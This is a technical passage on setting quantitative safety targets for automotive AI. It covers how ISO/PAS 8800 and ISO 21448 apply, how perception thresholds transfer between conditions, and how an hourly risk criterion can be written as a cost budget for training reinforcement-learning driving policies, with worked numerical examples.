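Clause 8.6 covers "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments" in such a case. ISO's free preview gives only the clause's title and its length of about one page, but Hawkins's example shows why a case needs both quantitative and qualitative support. The score of 0.90 is quantitative, but it may not apply to the car in traffic if any of three largely qualitative claims is false: that the German camera is comparable, that the labels are accurate, and that independent people assembled the test images.

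An error rate measured on deliberately difficult images also differs from the error rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 20% of signs in fog and 1% otherwise. If half the test images show fog, it misses 10.5% of signs, but on a route with fog 2% of the time, it misses about 1.4%. To estimate missed signs per 1,000 miles, a developer needs the second figure, which depends on how often fog occurs.

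### The missing component target

Hawkins's derivation starts from a permitted number of missed signs that someone else has worked out. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this number is already available, an assumption they say does not hold at Level 3. ISO 21448 only mentions two of the methods they consider essential for working it out, stochastic simulation and sensitivity analysis.

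Dividing the vehicle-level target among components matters less when the driver is attentive, because the target is then loose enough for a developer to test on the road, as in the lane-keeping example. BMW's Level 3 system takes over in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where the driver can't serve as an immediate fallback, so safety depends entirely on the components that detect danger and respond to it.

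A component's target also depends on the design around it. Suppose a car may overlook at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. With a single sensor, that is the sensor's limit too. With three sensors and a rule that two must detect the pedestrian, the car fails only if at least two miss. If each misses independently with probability $p$, the condition is approximately

$$3p^2 \le 10^{-5},$$

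which allows each sensor to miss about one pedestrian in 550. The requirement on the network has become about 180 times looser without any change in the vehicle's limit. If heavy spray blinds all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, however, no value of $p$ is good enough, and the developer has to change the design or restrict where the car may drive.

The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 expressly leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so the objection is stronger against the three documents as a set than against ISO/PAS 8800 alone. The backward method of Abbaspour and colleagues partly addresses the objection, since a developer can start with provisional component targets and correct them. But each correction needs a credible estimate of vehicle-level risk, which requires much of the same analysis.

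### A target met in clear weather

A component target may also hold in one condition and fail in another. ISO 21448's statistical example in Annex C.6.3.2, which separates a trigger from the resulting error, assumes a single environment. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a car detector that meets a target in one condition still meets it in another. The detector uses data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

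The detector consists of four neural networks trained from different random starting points. A detection is uncertain if the networks disagree about the car's position and size or assign low confidence to its presence. The detector rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so the motion planner never receives it. The performance target limits the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame. For a limit of 1%, a statistical procedure selects a threshold that meets the target with at least 95% probability, provided that later data resemble the data used for selection.

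Patel and Jung then applied the threshold unchanged in a second condition. They compared near with far distances, clear weather with rain, and two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The target was "applicable" in the new condition if a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections lay entirely within the limit, and "not applicable" if the interval lay entirely above it. Otherwise the result was undetermined.

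When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 transfers gave a clear result. At the 1% limit, the target failed in all five random splits of the data only when they moved one type of threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. That transfer also changed the detector, so it does not isolate the effect of the surroundings. Some changes in distance led to failure in one or three of the five splits. Rain led to failure only at looser limits, which they had included for exploration.

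Thresholds that passed at 1% were often of little use because they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as error-free, so a detector can meet the target by rejecting almost every detection. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects.

The tests in rain also showed that a common quality score can miss a rise in accepted errors. The score measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct detections from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In one comparison it rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. Before any detections were rejected, more of them were wrong in rain, and the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames. Neither change affects the score.

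All these results overstate the evidence, because successive frames show the same cars on the same road. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings as the independent units, only 5 of the 240 transfers gave a clear result. All five were passes at the loosest limit, 10%. The minimum number of independent units needed to show that a limit $\alpha$ holds, with error probability $\delta'$, is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta'}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

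and this assumes that no unit contains a wrong detection. For a limit of 1%, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 recordings and testing it another 368, in each condition. The nuScenes validation set has 150, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

The study shows that meeting a target in clear weather proves little about meeting it in rain or at a distance, but it does not firmly prove that the target fails in those conditions. Its detectors were far from production-ready. The nuScenes networks had about half the usual training, and their detections matched only 40% of the marked cars. The rainy recordings also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the extra errors.

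By the same formula, the car that brakes at shadows needs 59 passes without braking needlessly to support the 5% limit at an error probability of 5%. Driving under one bridge 59 times in the same light would not be enough, because a network with fixed weights would respond in much the same way each time. The developer needs a variety of bridges, and a separate set for wet roads if they change how the camera sees the shadow.

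### A policy with no answer key

Patel and Jung could count errors because people had marked the cars in the recordings. A driving policy trained by reinforcement learning has no comparable labels for the correct action. Slowing to either 45 or 48 km/h before a bend may be acceptable, and whether a lane change was wise may depend on what another driver does five seconds later.

ISO states that the specification is not restricted to particular AI methods, so its general requirements also apply to a learned policy. Its detailed guidance is narrower. The subclauses on refining requirements and the model assurance argument in an annex concern supervised learning. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the guidance on data applies to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. Their list omits reinforcement learning.

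Much of clause 9 applies readily to a driving policy. The developer can define the input space, trace each requirement to a hazard, and report conditions in which the policy falls short. If a separate, supervised network finds objects and the policy only chooses how to respond, the detailed guidance still applies to that network. But a policy that turns camera images directly into steering and braking has no intermediate labels to check.

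Some robustness tests also don't need a correct answer for every input. For example, the developer can run the same simulated scene with and without the bridge's shadow and compare the car's braking, even if neither run is ideal.

The data requirements need more adaptation. Hawkins's developer can inspect all 52,000 images before training, but a policy generates its own experience as it learns, so its inputs change with its behaviour even when the simulated town stays the same. For example, a policy that begins to keep a longer distance behind trucks will see more of the road ahead and more cars cutting into the gap. The developer must therefore examine the situations that the finished policy brings about, as well as the simulator and the mix of starting conditions.

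Per-frame accuracy has no direct equivalent for a policy either. An AI safety requirement can instead limit how often events such as needless braking occur, without prescribing the right action at every moment.

ISO is planning a successor series, which may bring more guidance. It had proposed a second part of ISO/PAS 8800, on general requirements, as another Publicly Available Specification, but abandoned that project on 16 March 2026. The entry for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* shows that a proposal for Part 2 as a full International Standard had arrived on 3 March. ISO has since registered the proposed standard in its work programme. It is to contain requirements that do not depend on the AI technology or its application, which later parts can refine for specific methods. ISO registered Part 1, on vocabulary and concepts, on 7 October 2026.

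A technical report with automotive examples is also in preparation. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* gives its starting date as 2 June 2026. The new series is still at an early stage, and the December 2024 edition remains the published specification.

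## Writing the criterion as a cost constraint per episode

The developer of a driving policy can write the tolerable rate of needless braking, $R_{HB}=10^{-3}$ per hour, as a cost budget $d$ for training. The standards do not explain how. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 contains a definition of safety that a designer could apply to a reward or objective function. The developer therefore has to decide which event to count, what cost to assign it and how much driving an episode represents, all of which affect $d$.

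### Which event carries the cost

The most direct choice is harm itself, with $c=1$ when somebody dies and $c=0$ otherwise. The budget for half an hour of driving is then $5\times10^{-8}$, half the hourly acceptance criterion, and the developer needs no conversion probabilities. But a policy at that limit causes an average of one death in 20 million episodes. Even if a policy were ten times as dangerous, a training run of 100,000 episodes would have a 95% chance of containing no deaths for the algorithm to learn from.

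At the permitted rates, needless braking happens 10,000 times as often as death, so a policy at the limit would brake needlessly about 50 times in the same training run. But the budget now depends on the three estimated probabilities that link a needless braking to a death.

The developer can also use a *surrogate cost*, which applies to a still more frequent event, such as a near miss, that stands in for rare harm. In an earlier example, one false collision prediction in 50 led to braking, so the limit was 0.05 false predictions per hour, or 0.025 per half-hour episode. At that rate, the training run would contain about 2,500 false predictions. However, if the policy decides how to respond to predictions, training can change how often a false one leads to braking. If the policy comes to brake after one false prediction in ten, the same limit permits five times as many needless brakings as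 the developer intended.

A cost on near misses has a similar weakness. If it applies whenever the time to a collision falls below 1.5 seconds, a policy can avoid it by staying at 1.6 seconds, which may be hardly any safer. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* points out that penalising only collisions gives a trajectory that barely avoids a crash the same score as a safer one.

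In the running example, a cost is recorded only at the step where needless braking begins. If every step of a two-second braking event had a cost of 1, a simulator with ten steps per second would record a cost of 20 for that one event. The developer also needs a rule for a car that briefly releases the brake and then brakes again, such as counting two braking events less than three seconds apart as one.

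### How much driving an episode represents

If an episode represents $h$ hours of driving, the budget is

$$d=R_{HB}\,h=10^{-3}\times0.5=5\times10^{-4}.$$

A policy at the limit brakes needlessly once in 2,000 half-hour episodes on average.

This budget is correct only if the episodes contain the same mix of roads, light and traffic as the operational design domain. In the running example, the car passes under a bridge in low sun 0.02 times per hour, so only one half-hour episode in a hundred contains such a pass. To avoid this waste, a developer can generate short episodes with exactly one pass each. The budget per episode is then $10^{-3}/0.02=0.05$, so the car may brake needlessly on 5% of passes. Keeping $5\times10^{-4}$ would make the requirement 100 times too strict.

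The developer can also keep half-hour episodes but include a pass in every second one, which makes passes 50 times as common as on the road. Each needless braking at a bridge should then cost 1/50, or 0.02. A policy that brakes needlessly on 5% of passes does so 0.025 times per episode on average, so its expected cost is $0.025\times0.02=5\times10^{-4}$, which equals the budget. The correction requires an estimate of how often the car meets low sun at a bridge on the road, and any error in that estimate affects the budget proportionally.

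Episodes may also vary in length, because the car reaches its destination or crashes. The developer can then let the budget grow with the time driven. If $\Delta t$ is the length of a step in hours, the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(c(s_t,a_t)-R_{HB}\,\Delta t\bigr)\right]\le 0.$$

Each hour of driving adds an allowance of $10^{-3}$, and each needless braking subtracts 1. This keeps the limit an hourly rate, but it gives slower trips a larger allowance. A policy that takes 30 minutes for a trip receives $5\times10^{-4}$, while one that takes 20 minutes for the same trip receives only about $3.3\times10^{-4}$. A policy could even lower its hourly rate of needless braking by waiting at the kerb. The developer can prevent this by counting only the time the car is moving, or by starting from a criterion per kilometre.

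### Counts, probabilities and discounted sums

The budget limits the expected *number* of needless brakings in an episode. Some designers of driving policies instead limit the *probability* that an episode contains at least one unwanted event. For rare, independent events the two are almost equal. If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean $d$, the probability of at least one is

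$$1-e^{-d}\approx d-\frac{d^2}{2},$$

which for $d=5\times10^{-4}$ is smaller than $d$ by only one part in 4,000.

Needless brakings at bridges may not be independent, though. Suppose one episode in 2,000 follows a road with ten similar bridges in low sun, and the car brakes at all of them. The probability of at least one needless braking is $5\times10^{-4}$, but the expected number is $5\times10^{-3}$, ten times the budget. The developer needs to limit the expected number, because the driver behind could react too late to any of the brakings. The two measures are equal if the episode ends at the first event, as simulated episodes often do after a collision.

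Many training algorithms use a *discounted* sum, in which a cost at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The discounted sum does not measure events per hour. With ten steps per second and $\gamma=0.99$, a needless braking one minute into the episode counts about 0.0024 instead of 1. If brakings are spread evenly over half an hour, the discounted sum is about 1/180 of their number. A developer who compared it with the budget $d=5\times10^{-4}$ would accept a policy that brakes needlessly 180 times as often as the budget allows. Dividing the budget by 180 corrects this only if the events are spread evenly.

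### A budget relative to human drivers

The developer can also express the limit as a multiple of human drivers' cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Both sides of the constraint refer to comparable driving. With $\kappa=1$ the policy must be at least as good as human drivers, and with $\kappa$ below 1 the constraint expresses a positive risk balance. $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the safety factor $\kappa_1$ in ISO 21448's emergency-braking example, which exceeds 1 because it multiplies the distance between events. A safety factor of 2 corresponds to $\kappa=0.5$.

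Choosing $\kappa$ involves judging what the public will accept. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2018) studied accepted risks in other fields and applied them to road traffic. They concluded that the acceptable accident rate varies with the group of people involved and the share of automated vehicles on the road. A single $\kappa$ for all road users and all stages of a fleet's growth would therefore be hard to justify.

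Some uncertain quantities cancel out in the relative form. If needless braking by a person is as likely to kill someone as needless braking by the policy, the developer can compare the two without knowing that probability. But the comparison still requires an estimate of how often people brake needlessly, which accident records don't contain.

A driving simulator can provide such data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) took its human baseline from the average performance of ten people who drove in a virtual-reality simulator under the same conditions as the policies. This works well for speed and frequent events, but not for rare events. If ten people drive for two hours each and brake needlessly at a true rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour, the expected number of needless brakings is 0.02. The developer would almost certainly record none, and the policy's budget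 would then be zero whatever the value of $\kappa$.

"Comparable" driving is also hard to define, because a driver partly determines which situations arise. In the following invented figures, a policy follows other cars closely and so has to handle more emergencies than a human driver does.

| | Policy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies per 1,000 hours | 10 | 2 |
| Share that end in a crash | 5% | 20% |
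| Crashes per 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The policy is four times as good as human drivers per emergency, but it creates five times as many emergencies, so it is 25% worse per hour. A developer who places people in the emergencies the automated car recorded, to see how they would have coped, is comparing performance per emergency. That comparison favors the policy because it leaves out the extra emergencies the policy creates.

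A policy can also avoid situations. Suppose it drives around the block to avoid a difficult left turn. If the human benchmark covers only the streets that the car used, the human drivers avoid the turn too, and the policy gets no credit for its caution. A fairer method is to fix everything that lies outside the driver's control, such as the starting point, destination, time and weather, and to leave all other choices to the driver. If $\omega$ stands for one such trip and $C(\omega)$ for the expected cost of driving it, the constraint is

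$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[C_{\pi}(\omega)\bigr]\le\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[C_{\text{human}}(\omega)\bigr].$$

Both averages cover the same trips. The developer still has to decide how to treat trips that the car refuses, for example because of fog. Leaving them out of both averages is reasonable if fog lies outside the operational design domain, but misleading if the policy refuses trips case by case, because the remaining trips will be the ones that suit it.

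### The same number of brakings at higher speed

A policy can stay within its budget and still cause more deaths than the acceptance criterion allows. The conversion from $10^{-7}$ deaths to $10^{-3}$ needless brakings per hour assumed that one collision in a hundred kills someone, $P(S\mid C)=0.01$. Suppose the policy earns more reward by driving faster, and at the higher speed three collisions in a hundred are fatal. The budget limits only the number of brakings, so nothing in the constraint discourages this. With the other probabilities unchanged, the fatality rate is

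$$10^{-3}\times0.1\times0.1\times0.03=3\times10^{-7}\text{ per hour}.$$

Over 100 million hours, a fleet with this policy would cause 30 deaths instead of 10 and brake needlessly the same number of times. This is a practical danger because training rewards progress, and driving faster is an easy way to make it.

Making the cost depend on severity solves this problem. At each needless braking, the developer estimates the probability $q$ that it will kill someone, given the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle behind and other relevant factors, and sets $c=q$. The budget is then the acceptance criterion for half an hour of driving, $5\times10^{-8}$ expected deaths. For the slower policy, $q$ averages $10^{-4}$, so $5\times10^{-4}$ needless brakings per episode just meet the budget. For the faster policy, $q$ averages $3\times10^{-4}$, so the same number of brakings produces three times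 the budgeted cost. The faster policy must then brake needlessly only a third as often, or drive more slowly when another vehicle is close behind.

This cost also rises if the policy makes close followers more common, which partly addresses Putze and colleagues' objection that the conversion probabilities depend on the system. Several hazardous behaviours can also share one budget, so the developer doesn't have to fix in advance how much of it each behaviour may use. For example, if yielding too late to a pedestrian has $q=0.01$, it has the same cost as 100 average needless brakings by the slower policy.

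Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a model that could supply part of this estimate. It starts from the change in speed that road user $A$ experiences in a collision with $B$. If both are travelling in the same direction, as in a rear-end collision, this change is

$$\Delta v_A=|v_B-v_A|\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},$$

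where $m$ is mass and $v$ is speed. At other angles, the model replaces the difference in speed with the speed of one road user relative to the other. If a 2,500 kg van at 100 km/h runs into a 1,500 kg car that has slowed to 60 km/h, the car's speed changes by 25 km/h and the van's by 15 km/h. A logistic curve fitted to American crash data then converts the change in speed into the probability of at least a serious injury:

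$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

The coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_{\text{area}}$ come from the data, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve because the same change in speed injures them more severely.

The first drawback of this remedy is that it depends on the accuracy of the model. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) notes that the curve never falls to zero, although a collision without any change in speed should cause no harm. Geisslinger considers this insignificant because he expects no collisions of this kind. It could matter for needless braking, since many rear-end collisions are gentle bumps and the model may overestimate their harm. The model also predicts serious injuries rather than deaths, so a developer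 with a criterion for deaths needs a further conversion.

A weighted cost is also harder to estimate than a count. Suppose 1% of needless brakings are so dangerous that they account for half the total cost. To estimate the average cost with the same precision, the developer needs about 25 times as many brakings as when all cost the same.

Weights also imply exchange rates between different outcomes. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a Google patent example in which a truck blocks an automated car's view of a traffic light. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which gives a penalty of 2. Interference with a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50 and is certain, so its penalty is 50. The interference therefore counts 25 times as much as a 0.01% chance of the collision. A constrained problem avoids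 this trade because the turn is part of the reward, which cannot offset the cost. It still needs an exchange rate between minor and severe injuries if both count against the same budget.

The developer can avoid setting that rate by using a separate budget for each level of severity. Warg and colleagues' quantitative risk norm does this by setting a frequency limit for each class of consequence. The pedestrian example in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* defines the classes by impact speed, which a simulator can record directly. With separate budgets, preventing bruises cannot compensate for a death, but the developer has to meet several small budgets instead of one.

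### A better total with more harm to pedestrians

A single budget for all harm can also hide the kind of shift between groups that Koopman objects to. Suppose that in a million hours human drivers harm 8 car occupants and 2 pedestrians, while the policy harms 2 car occupants and 4 pedestrians. Harm to pedestrians doubles, but total harm falls from 10 to 6, so the policy still meets a relative constraint with $\kappa=0.8$, which allows 8.

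Simulations with Geisslinger's trajectory planner show that this is possible even when two versions of the planner have almost the same total estimated harm. The planner considers many paths for the next few seconds and selects one by a weighted sum of risk, progress and comfort. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger tested versions with different rules for distributing risk and added up the estimated harm from the collisions.

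| Rule for distributing risk | Occupants of the automated car | Other road users | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the car's occupants first | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Minimise total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equalise risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Combination of several principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

The totals equal the sum of the first two columns, which suggests that vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, are counted in the second. The planner that protects its own occupants first has a total only 2% higher than the combined version but causes more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users. Both would meet a limit of 16 on total harm. Geisslinger notes that the difference is hardly visible in a single scenario because the planned paths are so similar. A developer therefore has to record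 harm by group to find it.

The corresponding remedy is a separate constraint for each group $g$, in addition to the one on the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_g]\le\kappa_g\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[C_g]\quad\text{for every } g,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_g C_g\Bigr]\le\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\Bigl[\sum_g C_g\Bigr].$$

Here $C_g$ is the harm to group $g$ in one episode. With $\kappa=0.8$ and $\kappa_g=1$, total harm must be at least a fifth lower than with human drivers, and no group may suffer more harm than it does with them. For a half-hour episode, the budgets are $4\times10^{-6}$ harms in total and $10^{-6}$ for pedestrians. The policy above causes $2\times10^{-6}$ harms to pedestrians per episode, so it fails. A policy that slows down near pedestrians and harms 2.5 occupants and 1.5 pedestrians per million hours would pass, but its trips would take longer.

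Koopman and Widen argue for a combination of this kind, in which automated vehicles achieve a positive risk balance under comparable conditions and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) goes further and argues that a vehicle's decisions must account for the risk from each individual road user's perspective. Group constraints do not achieve that, because they average over the members of each group.

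The developer also has to decide which groups to distinguish. Grouping people by how they travel makes sense because their physical protection depends on it. Grouping them by age or sex is more delicate. *Risk Management Core* cites a 2017 report by the German ethics commission, under which an automated vehicle may not distinguish between people by personal features in an unavoidable accident. A budget that gives children extra protection in ordinary driving differs from choosing a victim, but the developer would have to show that the budget does not lead the policy to choose victims.

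Classes of scenario can also have their own constraints. A limit of 5% for passes under one particular bridge in low sun would rule out a policy that brakes there every time, even if that policy meets a limit on the average over all bridges. Because the policy's weights are fixed, it would in practice have to stop braking there to meet the 5% limit. Such a limit also helps with ISO 21448's condition on known scenarios.

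Not every class needs a constraint. Werling and colleagues estimate that a car encounters a tree falling across a motorway lane in a traffic jam about $6\times10^{-9}$ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and one such collision in ten causes an injury of the severity in question, the injury rate is $6\times10^{-10}$ per hour, which they accept without any safety measure. If a car that can change lanes never reacted to a vehicle partly blocking its lane, the injury rate would be $2\times10^{-3}$ per hour, so this class needs its own requirement.

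The drawbacks of separate constraints grow with their number. Four groups, three levels of severity and 25 classes of scenario give 300 combinations. If the developer divides the budget of $5\times10^{-8}$ deaths evenly among the 25 classes, each receives $2\times10^{-9}$, and most classes will have far too few events for a direct estimate. A policy that does much better than required on motorways cannot use the unused allowance in town, even if that would lower the total harm. The table of simulated harm gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The planner that equalises risk causes the least harm to vulnerable road users, but its total harm is 33% higher than that of the combined version. With enough constraints, there may be no policy that satisfies all of them.

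### Limits in published policies and planners

Researchers who train driving policies often choose the limit themselves. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch et al., 2022) uses a threshold of 0.001 for the probability of violating a safety constraint in an episode. It lists the threshold among the algorithm's settings, next to the learning rate, and uses 0.01 for one of the algorithms in the comparison. If a violation means a collision and an episode, such as a left turn, takes one minute, 0.001 per episode is 0.06 per hour, or one collision in about 17 hours. At an assumed 30 mph, an American driver has a police-reported crash about once in 10,000 hours. The threshold is suitable for comparing algorithms, but meeting it is little evidence of safety on the road.

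Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) come closer to an acceptance criterion in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. Before training, they calculate which actions keep the probability of meeting a specification above a threshold, and the policy may choose only among those. They describe the threshold as an acceptable level of risk and give 0.99 for "no collision" as an example. At that limit, a car that made ten unprotected left turns a day could average one collision every ten days. The method would work with a stricter value, but the user has to supply it.

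Some limits do not refer to a rate of events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020), human experts usually design the risk signal, which takes a large value in unsafe states, so the unit of the budget depends on the experts' scale. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers driving through intersections, limits the expected future cost of an action in each state instead of the average cost over episodes. This is stricter, because a safe stretch of road cannot compensate for a dangerous one. But in some states, such as when a van is already skidding towards the car, no action meets the limit.

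Geisslinger and colleagues use a planner that is not trained by reinforcement learning, and they relate its risk limit to the risk accepted in traffic. For each possible path, the planner calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm $H$. It discards paths whose risk exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, $R_{\max}$, unless every path does. In that case, it ignores progress and comfort and considers only risk.

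Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of $R_{\max}$, but add that public acceptance requires significantly higher safety. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) makes a first attempt to quantify the accepted risk by comparing automated vehicles with other types of mobility. It accounts for ethical and psychological influences on acceptance and borrows its approach from drug approval, where regulators weigh risks against benefits.

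In one of Geisslinger's examples, an automated car follows a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes because it would otherwise stay far below its target speed. With $R_{\max}=10^{-7}$, it stays behind the scooter, although no rule about overtaking requires it to. Geisslinger chose this value only to illustrate the difference in behaviour.

The example's limit of $R_{\max}=10^{-7}$ is very different from the European figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. $R_{\max}$ applies to a plan for the next two seconds, and its harm scale refers to serious injuries instead of deaths. An hour contains 1,800 such periods, so a car that always drove at the limit could accumulate a risk of $1.8\times10^{-4}$ per hour. To derive $R_{\max}$ from an hourly criterion, a developer must know how often the car comes near the limit.

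A stricter limit on each plan does not guarantee a lower average either. With a basic version of the planner, lowering $R_{\max}$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised the average risk from $7.1\times10^{-5}$ to $8.6\times10^{-5}$ per time step. With the version that combines several ethical principles, total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 at $10^{-5}$, then rose to 12.73 at $10^{-6}$. Geisslinger suspects that the simulation is partly the cause, because the other road users follow fixed paths and may hit a car that slows down or stops. The effect may therefore be smaller in real traffic. A developer who uses such a filter still has to measure the average cost per episode and compare it with $d$.

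Other researchers derive limits on driving decisions directly from a quantitative criterion. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) provides constraints on tactical and operational decisions that account for the system's capabilities and external conditions and are intended to meet quantitative risk acceptance criteria. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose that the system predict the probability of each class of consequence while driving, compare it with the risk norm and adjust its tactical decisions until the probabilities are within the norm. It might slow down, for example, where pedestrians are likely to step out from between parked cars. A developer could use the same calculation in training by counting the expected harm at the policy's chosen speed as a cost.

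## Training a driving policy under a cost budget

To keep a policy within a budget of $d=5\times10^{-4}$ needless brakings per half-hour episode, a training algorithm has to let the policy drive in simulation, estimate its expected cost and adjust the policy, because nobody can determine a network's expected cost from its weights alone. Some algorithms limit the average cost over episodes, some give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others check every action before the car carries it out. An acceptance criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour is an average over all driving, so a limit on the average cost matches it most directly.

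### A price that follows the cost

The most common method turns the budget into a price. If $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost per episode, the algorithm works with

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

It first improves the policy at the current price $\lambda$, as if $\lambda$ were an ordinary penalty. Then it measures the average cost $\hat J_c$ over a batch of episodes and updates the price:

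$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, so the designer does not have to guess the right penalty.

The brisk policy has a reward of 100 and 0.02 needless brakings per episode, and the cautious policy has a reward of 95 and 0.004. The budget is 0.005. Suppose the penalty per needless braking starts at 100 and the step size $\eta$ is 2,000. The brisk policy scores higher at that penalty but is 0.015 over budget, so each update adds 30. After eight updates the penalty is 340, above the 312.5 at which the two policies score equally, and the algorithm switches to the cautious policy. The cautious policy is 0.001 under budget, so the penalty then falls by 2 per update until the brisk policy scores higher again for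 a single round.

From then on, training produces the brisk policy in one round out of 16, and the average cost over all rounds is exactly 0.005. But a developer releases only one policy, and if training stops in a round that produces the brisk policy, the released car brakes needlessly four times as often as the budget allows.

A real network changes gradually instead of jumping between two policies, but its cost can swing above and below the budget in a similar way. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from control engineering to damp these swings. It adjusts the penalty weight on cost according to the current excess over the budget, the excess accumulated so far and whether the cost is rising. With the ordinary update to this weight, reward dropped sharply early in training and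 varied more between runs.

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the budget into each update instead. The algorithm estimates how a small change $\Delta$ in the network's weights would alter reward and cost, and solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_c+b^{\top}\Delta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\varepsilon.$$

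Here $g$ and $b$ are the estimated gradients of reward and cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the estimates are still usable, and $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour. If no permitted step would bring the policy within budget, the algorithm takes a step that lowers the cost.

Wen and colleagues adapted this approach to driving in 2020. According to *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the approach was the first of its family to guarantee steady improvement on constrained problems, but it needs more computation and is sensitive to approximation and sampling errors. Like the multiplier method, it limits only the average cost.

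### The worst outcomes

A limit on the average treats ten needless brakings in one episode the same as one in each of ten episodes. A designer who wants to distinguish them can use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes. With $\beta=0.25$, it is the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes.

For rare events this changes less than one might expect. If fewer than a quarter of all episodes have any cost, the worst quarter contains all of it, and

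$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{0.25}.$$

A policy exactly at the budget of $5\times10^{-4}$ has a CVaR of $2\times10^{-3}$, so limiting the CVaR to $2\times10^{-3}$ is the same requirement as limiting the average to $5\times10^{-4}$. A CVaR limit is a separate constraint only if $\beta$ is smaller than the share of episodes with needless braking. At $\beta=10^{-4}$, a policy that brakes needlessly once in one episode out of 2,000 has a CVaR of 1. A policy that does so ten times in one episode out of 20,000 has the same average but a CVaR of 5. The CVaR at this $\beta$ therefore reflects clustering that the average misses, but estimating it requires many examples of the worst 1 in 10,000 episodes.

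Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, apply CVaR to the reward, which drops by 50 for a collision. Their policy maximises the average reward over the worst quarter of predicted outcomes ($\beta = 0.25$). This makes the policy more careful but imposes no cap, so it cannot by itself show that a rate stays below a limit. Across values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1, smaller values generally reduced violations, but when $\beta$ was too small the car treated normal traffic as hazardous and stopped moving.

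### Checking every action

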